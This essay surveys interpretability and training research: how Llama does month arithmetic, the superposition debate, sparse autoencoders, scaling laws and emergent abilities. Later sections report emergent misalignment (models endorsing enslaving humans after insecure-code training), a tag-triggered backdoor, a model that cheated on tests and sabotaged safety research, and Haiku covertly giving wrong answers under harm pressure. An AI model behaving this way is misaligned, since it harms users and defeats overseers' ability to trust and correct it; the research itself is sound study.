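- The explanation covers a choice between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 80% when it has to produce the right name from its whole vocabulary.

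Later work suggests that the phrase "the circuit" may be misleading. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a given task. They found several circuits, with little overlap between them.

### Six months after August

Months repeat in a cycle of twelve, so "What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem in ordinary language. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the months and the days of the week in circles. The obvious guess is that a language model uses the same method as the small network, moving half a turn around the circle from August to February.

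*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests this guess on Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, and finds it wrong. The model treats August as 8, works out 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February.

The best evidence comes from swapping internal states between questions. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model output 14. Across month questions, this second swap produced the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting cases where the model added an extra 100 and said 114, and it never produced the name of a month.

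Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in one of the model's 32 layers. Disabling those neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The model also uses the same 28 neurons for hours and days of the week.

Like the small network, the 28 neurons in Llama represent numbers as angles on several circles at once. But their circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which suits decimal numbers, and none repeats every 12. On the circle that repeats every 10, 4 and 14 have the same angle, but on the longer circles their angles differ. A plausible reason for the difference between the two methods is that the small network was trained only on sums with one modulus, while Llama's training text is full of ordinary numbers, so Llama learned a general method of addition and reuses it for months.

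The explanation also accounts for a pattern in Llama's mistakes. On questions with offsets of up to 24 months, the model is always right when the answer falls within the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count passes December. If the model were counting around a circle of twelve, passing December would be no harder than passing any other month. Even when the model answered incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, the researchers could often recover the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30) from its internal state.

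Queloz and Beckmann argue that finding a general circuit like this one gives us some reason to trust a model on new questions, if the circuit controls the answer. With months it often doesn't, because the model makes the error after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February, so the step where it most often goes wrong is still unexplained.

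## Whether a network's concepts can be separated

Feucht and colleagues traced one of Llama's abilities, addition, to 28 neurons. Explaining the whole model would require describing what each of its roughly 460,000 neurons does, and for years most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Many neurons respond to things with no obvious connection, which suggested that networks mix their concepts together. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish this view said it was mostly a mistake.

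### Five features in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and also to the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make a model harder to explain, because someone who knows only that 4e:55 is active can't tell whether the model has seen a cat or a car.

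The standard explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. A language model has to represent so many people, places and topics that it could easily need more features than it has neurons.

The simplest case is a network that stores five features, A to E, in two neurons. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To store a feature, the network sets its two activations to the coordinates of that feature's arrow. To store two features at once, it adds their arrows. To read a feature, it multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the two products. When only one feature is stored,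 the result is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow of the feature being read. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for its neighbours B and E are each cos 72° ≈ 0.31.

| Feature | Reading with A active | Reading with A and B active | Reading with A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
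| D | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can remove most of these errors by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. That leaves only A in the first case, and only A and B in the second. In the third case the method fails badly, removing both A and C and leaving only B, which wasn't present.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about one input in 1,000. Only half of the possible pairs cause the failure, so the network fails on about 0.05% of inputs. If it instead used each neuron for one feature and ignored the other three features, it would miss an active feature on about 3% of inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, so the pentagon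 would be a bad design.

The larger Olmo 3 model's vector has 5,120 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by only about 0.014, where 1 means they point the same way. A network can therefore represent far more than 5,120 features with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this could happen. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons, using directions that are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the features wouldn't overlap.

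### Pulling the features apart

If superposition is right, the features are still in the network, and someone who knew the directions of the arrows could recover them. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presented an early example, from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The method has four steps:

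1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations, here 512 numbers for each token.
2. Expand them into many more units, for example 4,096. Each unit is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, with negative totals set to zero.
3. Use those units to reconstruct the original 512 numbers.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce two things at once, the reconstruction error and the total activity of the units:

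   SAE loss = (size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₄₀₉₆)

The u's are the activations of the units, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. A larger λ forces more units to zero on each token but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers then read the texts that activate each unit most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

Many of the units were easy to name. Anthropic found separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 the company applied the method to one of its commercial models and found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set this unit to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, so the unit influenced what the model wrote.

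An SAE only approximates the model, and the part it misses can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed true, although converting the loss into computing power is difficult.

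In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported disappointing results from using SAEs for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. The team compared a detector built from around 20 SAE units with a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the model's raw activations, trained on labelled prompts. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE detector did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team cut back its work on SAEs.

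SAEs could fail to detect harmful prompts and still help explain a model, since these are different tasks. But if their units were really the model's own concepts, we would expect a few of them to capture something as important as a harmful request. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still calls SAEs a valuable tool.

### Why "IN" points to "utions"

Even a perfect list of a model's features would not explain how they connect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue in moving from explaining single answers to explaining a model in general. Features in different parts of a model interact through the residual stream, the vector that each token carries through the layers. If many features share this vector, some will end up strongly connected by accident. An interference weight is an accidental connection between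 two interpretable parts that is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) identifies specific examples of interference in a trained language model. The researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights on English text and code. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 more readable features using a transcoder, which is related to the SAE and predicts the output of the feed-forward part from its input. They then multiplied out the model's weights to get the strength of the direct connection between every pair of parts, such as how much seeing the token "IN" raises or lowers the score of "E" as the next token.

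The model has 4,096 tokens, so it has about 16.8 million token-to-token connections. All of them pass through a vector of 256 numbers, and just 2.1 million weights determine them. Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and a change that improves one will shift many others.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only ever makes the predictions worse, but someone reading the weights would naturally take it for something the model had learned. The model still gives "E" a high score because every route through the network scores it fairly high, while the wrong tokens that score highest differ from route to route and so fall behind "E" when the scores are combined.

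To tell useful connections from accidental ones, Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effectiveness (how much the model's output probabilities change without it) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it). By effectiveness, "utions" fell to about a thousandth of the best connections from "IN", and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1. The remaining 15% amounted to about 50 million connections, because multiplying out the weights had produced 331 million. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections were helpful on average. Preserving just 90% of the total helpfulness would still require about 8 million connections, more than the number of weights in the original model.

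Turner and colleagues suspect that other units would give a simpler description, for instance if the model treats tokens as members of groups such as languages or parts of speech. Their result is unusually hard to blame on the SAE method, because the "utions" connection runs between two tokens, and nobody disputes what tokens stand for.

### The cat, the car and the letter V

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers never needed to decompose neurons. He helped make the original case for superposition, so his change of mind attracted a lot of attention. He also works for Goodfire, whose business depends on interpretability, but others can check his claims about individual neurons fairly easily.

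Researchers had identified the cat and car neuron partly by having a program generate the image that activates it most. Such a program takes shortcuts, and because InceptionV1's training data was full of cats and dogs, it tended to add fur and whiskers to everything. Cammarata kept the generated images closer to real photographs and also looked at what lowers the neuron's value. As Gao (2026) recounts in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything"), Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all activate it, and round objects suppress it. This explanation is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that contain neither.

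The most persuasive evidence for superposition had been a circuit in the same model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps in recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition predicts.

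Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The original design still gives messy late layers when he retrains it, so the result applies to better-designed networks and not to the original.

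He also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Gao, he cut a layer of 480 neurons that detect curves and similar shapes down to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, those 10 should have each responded to a mix of unrelated shapes. Instead each one covered a broader category, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that had detected curves at particular angles. This is good evidence against superposition, although curves may be an easy case. Superposition works best for rare features, and curves are much more common in photographs than any particular surname is in text.

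For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counts each neuron as two halves, because in modern models a strongly negative activation can have a different job from a strongly positive one. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

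The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things. In his example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but a clever person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. It is much more convincing if researchers watch the neuron change in copies of the network saved during training, which Cammarata says they can now do, than if they work out the chain afterwards. He acknowledges the problem of definition and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

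Goodfire followed up in November with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, or "experts". When they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages are unrelated to the description. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its stronger activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are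 genuinely polysemantic.

If they are right about most neurons, the problem SAEs were meant to solve may barely exist. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already found that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE units.

### What a neuron adds

Earlier work mostly studied what makes a neuron active. Two Anthropic posts from November 2026, including *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), instead study what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the token's vector, so its contribution varies much less than the inputs that can trigger it.

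For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". It looks like a typical polysemantic neuron to someone who doesn't know the program's name, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap revisited three objections to studying neurons:

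- **Neurons mix concepts.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- **The code changes between layers.** They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** This turned out to be true. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

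The 1% figure is weaker evidence about superposition than it first appears. Superposition relies on unrelated features rarely being active together, so even a thoroughly mixed neuron would seldom contribute two features at once. The stronger evidence is that neurons like the John neuron add the same thing in different settings.

The results also depend on the J-lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the outputs. It estimates which words a vector will make the model more likely to produce. The J-lens averages over many positions in text, and the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Because it describes everything in words, it also seems better suited to the John neuron than to one that, for example, carries a digit.

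Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons picked out harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than a trained alternative at a similar task in Google DeepMind's tests. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

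### Readable neurons, unexplained answers

Many researchers remain unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's report on the debate (2026). Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand under 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cammarata is counting neurons with a job that someone can name, but naming a neuron's job doesn't explain the computation it is part of. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the model worked out that the question was about the fourth Gospel. Similarly, someone might correctly label one of Llama's addition neurons "numbers ending in 4" without knowing that the model was adding by means of angles on circles.

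An explanation also has to combine a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No one can follow a computation with 286,000 parts, however clearly each is labelled. Individual questions are probably easier to answer, since a single behaviour may depend on only a few of those neurons, as month arithmetic does, but the number is a serious problem for explaining everything a model does.

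Another objection is that the difficulty depends on the range of inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, gibberish, or a made-up pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. Superposition would be most likely to cause trouble on these inputs, because they can activate features together that almost never occur together in training. In the pentagon example, this would be like deliberately giving the network A and C together.

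People may disagree partly because they are looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise. Superposition is more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 460,000 neurons all write to a vector of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct that neurons are readable, and Turner and colleagues could also be correct that the connections between readable parts are full of accidents.

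### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the neuron descriptions better by defining "one job" in advance and having people use each description to predict activations without knowing which method produced it. They should compare neurons with SAE units and random directions, using near misses as well as random text. For a Colorado neuron, a passage about skiing in Utah is a much better test than a soup recipe. The tests should also include the strange inputs that testingthewaters lists. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

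Superposition predicts that a modern language model contains at least one feature spread across neurons with unrelated functions, and that a later part of the model recovers it. One clear case, confirmed by interventions, would show that Cammarata's account is incomplete, and many would show that it is wrong. If several teams searched hard and found none, there would be serious reason to doubt the standard account, at least for neurons.

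Neither result would show that researchers can explain what models do. To show that, they would have to take a behaviour nobody has explained, such as Llama's conversion of 14 into February, and use the neurons' labels to predict which interventions would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

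## Why training produces abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted

If researchers worked out how Llama turns 14 into February, they still wouldn't know why training gave it that method, or whether a bigger model trained on more text would use another one. Those questions are about the training process, which developers also don't fully understand. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques aimed at particular abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a network to predict an enormous amount of text. Researchers can often forecast how well a network will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do as a result, and worse still at forecasting how it will behave.

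### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models, fitted a formula to the results and published it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My favourite colour is" will end. A and α set how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and B and β do the same for a limited amount of text. Hoffmann's team got the best fit to their results with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

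DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the last term, so Gopher had too little text for its size. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same computing power, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. The team built that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests, which makes this one of the results in deep learning closest to a normal scientific prediction.

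The constants apply to only one way of training, though. The formula counts tokens without regard to their quality, so a page of boilerplate counts the same as a page of a textbook. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much text quality matters by combining model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from each of those years. Better text cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, so the exact factors may not hold for frontier models.

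L is an average over every token in the test text, so a model can lower it by getting better at chemistry or at placing commas. The formula has no separate term for each skill, so it doesn't predict how good a model will be at chemistry.

### Ten steps in a row

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did far better. This was worrying because tests on small models might not show what a large one could do.

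Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and the model's mistakes are independent of each other. Its chance of getting the whole task right is its accuracy on one step, raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
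|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model's ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test gives marks only for perfect answers, even if counting correct steps would show steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, and they produced fake jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

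This explains the shape of many of the curves, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, which requires knowing the accuracy per step on the particular task, and the loss doesn't give that. The harsh score is also often the one people care about, because a program with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't work. On a task with 100 steps, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. So a small, smooth improvement can determine whether a model can do a day's work on its own.

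Some jumps also appear in smooth measures of performance. The late jump in the modular addition network, for example, shows up in the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had been forming gradually well before the jump, so somebody looking inside the network could have seen the ability coming. But they could only measure the circuit's growth once they had worked out what the circuit was.

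Park complains that no systematic theory explains why some abilities appear abruptly, or predicts which kinds of reasoning will appear at a given scale. Schaeffer's argument partly addresses the first complaint but not the second.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. OpenAI's post reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

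*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and has grown by about 17% a year since.

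A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown. If a developer doubled both the size and the training text of the 70-billion-weight model above every year, Hoffmann's formula gives a fall in loss of 0.046 in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.030 in the third. To speed up sevenfold, a developer would have to scale up far faster than before or change something that the formula treats as fixed, such as the quality of the text.

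One possibility is that AI systems are now helping to improve their own training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A pseudonymous forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once and caught up using computing power it already had. The data fit this rather well, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Data from one company can't settle which explanation is right, but if the earlier rate was unusually low because OpenAI was stuck, the figure of seven exaggerates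 how fast things are moving now.

OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train on more code, he points out, so a test on code could make them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that measuring loss on code or on web pages made little difference for 19 open models. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

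During the three flat years, OpenAI's models learned to work through long problems in mathematics and programming. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards correct solutions, and pretraining loss doesn't measure that improvement. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

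Ivanov tried to measure this effect by fitting a line that uses a model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have happened with no improvement in loss. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so overall ability looks fairly predictable, but this doesn't show that we can predict which abilities make up the total.

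In 2026 the mismatch seems to have gone the other way, with the loss curve bending sharply while two broad indices of ability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before answering. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. His claim is sweeping, but a scaling law certainly couldn't have predicted which abilities would appear.

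### Insecure code and sleeping pills

Behaviour is harder to predict than ability. *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues in early 2025, gives a clear example. The team trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples, all of them about code. In each one, a user asks for help and the reply contains a security hole without mentioning it. The team removed examples with comments or variable names that gave the hole away.

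They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they endorsed harming or dominating people. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The team had picked questions that brought the behaviour out, so 20% is not the rate for everyday use, but training a model to write slightly worse code should not have produced any such answers.

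A comparison model trained on secure answers to the same kind of request didn't misbehave, so extra training on code was not the cause. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users asked for it, say for a class on computer security. That model hardly misbehaved either. The code was identical, so the misbehaviour apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. In a third model's training examples, the replies were insecure only when the user's message contained a particular tag. Without the tag, this model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, and with it about half the time. Someone testing the model without knowing about the tag would almost certainly have passed it.

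Betley's team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, they tested whether other researchers would have expected it. They showed them a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real ones as highly surprising.

A few months later, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training, and found a small number of units that had become more active. In ordinary text, the most important unit was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activation in the normal GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misbehaving model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred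 harmless examples also made the misbehaving model aligned again.

This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, because the intervention worked in both directions. It also suggests why the effects of the training spread so far beyond code. GPT-4o had already learned to imitate unpleasant people from its pretraining text. Strengthening that pattern makes insecure code more likely, and it takes a smaller change to the weights than learning a new rule that applies only to code.

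Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested this idea on small open models, using bad medical advice instead of insecure code. Training made the models misbehave generally. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They found that the general solution was more stable and lowered the loss more for a given size of change to the weights. In a sense, broad misbehaviour was easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour, though most people would expect the opposite.

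The same thing can happen in more realistic training. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As in the security class example, the new context meant that the same act no longer implied a bad character. This strange remedy would have been very hard to find without some idea of why the misbehaviour spreads.

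The explanation is seriously limited because researchers found it only after the unexpected behaviour had appeared. The toxic persona feature can help to identify a misaligned model once it exists, but developers can't use it to predict which future datasets will imply something unpleasant about the assistant. Similarly, OpenAI had no obvious reason to expect that rewarding a nerdy personality would lead a model to mention goblins.

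### Theories of learning

Large neural networks can do well on examples they weren't trained on, which classical statistics would not have predicted. It implies that a model with far more adjustable numbers than training examples should memorise those examples and fail on anything new. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, so that there was no pattern linking pictures to labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Networks of the same design and size, trained on the correct labels, did well on new pictures. A network's size therefore can't explain whether it will learn something general.

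Nguyen lists several partial answers. Researchers have found that making a network bigger can first worsen its performance on new examples and then improve it. They have also found that the training procedure favours some solutions over others, even when all of them fit the data. Theorems show that a large enough network can represent almost any function. This explains how a network could learn arithmetic, but it applies equally to almost anything else the network might learn. According to Nguyen, researchers still can't say in general when an input is so unlike the training data that a network will become unreliable, which a developer would want to know before releasing a model.

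Theory has done better at predicting the settings for training. The mathematics is much simpler for an infinitely wide network, and researchers can use it to work out how the best learning rate should change as a real network grows. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues used this to tune a model with 40 million weights and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model. Engineers in other fields rely on this kind of theory, but it doesn't predict what the model will learn.

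Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed a theory in 2023 that addresses the puzzle about abilities more directly. They suppose that a network learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those needed most often for the training text. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then the combined frequency of all skills after the first n is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, a model that has learned 10 skills lacks the one it needs about 6% of the time. This falls to 0.6% with 100 skills and 0.06% with 1,000. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, this gives the term A/N^α in the scaling law.

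On this theory, abilities can appear suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth, because the curve is the sum of thousands of small jumps. Michaud's team confirmed this on an artificial task they built from separate skills. Their evidence from language models is only suggestive, because nobody has a good way to list the skills in ordinary text.

Park thinks that existing tools provide only fragments, not a theory. Nguyen is a little more hopeful and mentions recent arguments that a science of deep learning is beginning to emerge, centred on the statistics of the learning process. They disagree less than it seems, since most of the successes so far concern loss and training settings, while Park is asking about concepts and reasoning. Even if Michaud's theory is right, it predicts how much the 1,001st skill will lower the loss, but not whether that skill is rhyming or finding security holes.

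## What in-depth study of an existing model involves

No theory predicts what a training run will produce, so anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does has to study that model. The work has a natural order, though researchers often repeat steps. They get access to the model, map the behaviour, read the internal state, change it, trace the behaviour to training, and try to prove their own explanation wrong.

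In a short study from November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Instead of openly refusing, the model often picked the wrong answer, which a user couldn't easily tell apart from ignorance. The researchers call this harm pressure. They ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, so its conclusions are less settled than those of a full paper.

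### Getting access

Researchers can map a behaviour using only a chat window. They need the model's weights to read and change its internal state, and the training data or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to trace the behaviour back to training.

Goel's team had the finished model and its base model, the version before post-training. They also had a ready-made set of features from a crosscoder, a tool that is related to the sparse autoencoder and finds features shared by several layers.

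### Mapping the behaviour

Before looking inside a model, researchers need to know when the behaviour occurs. Goel's team used pairs of prompts that differed only in the statement of intent, so this statement must have caused the drop. Two-choice questions can be scored automatically, which matters when researchers have to repeat a test after every intervention.

Haiku got 62 of the 129 questions right, or about 48%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a model that always hid the right answer would score 0%. This counts against the most sinister explanation, that the model works out the right answer and then systematically gives the other one, although it could still be doing that on about half the questions.

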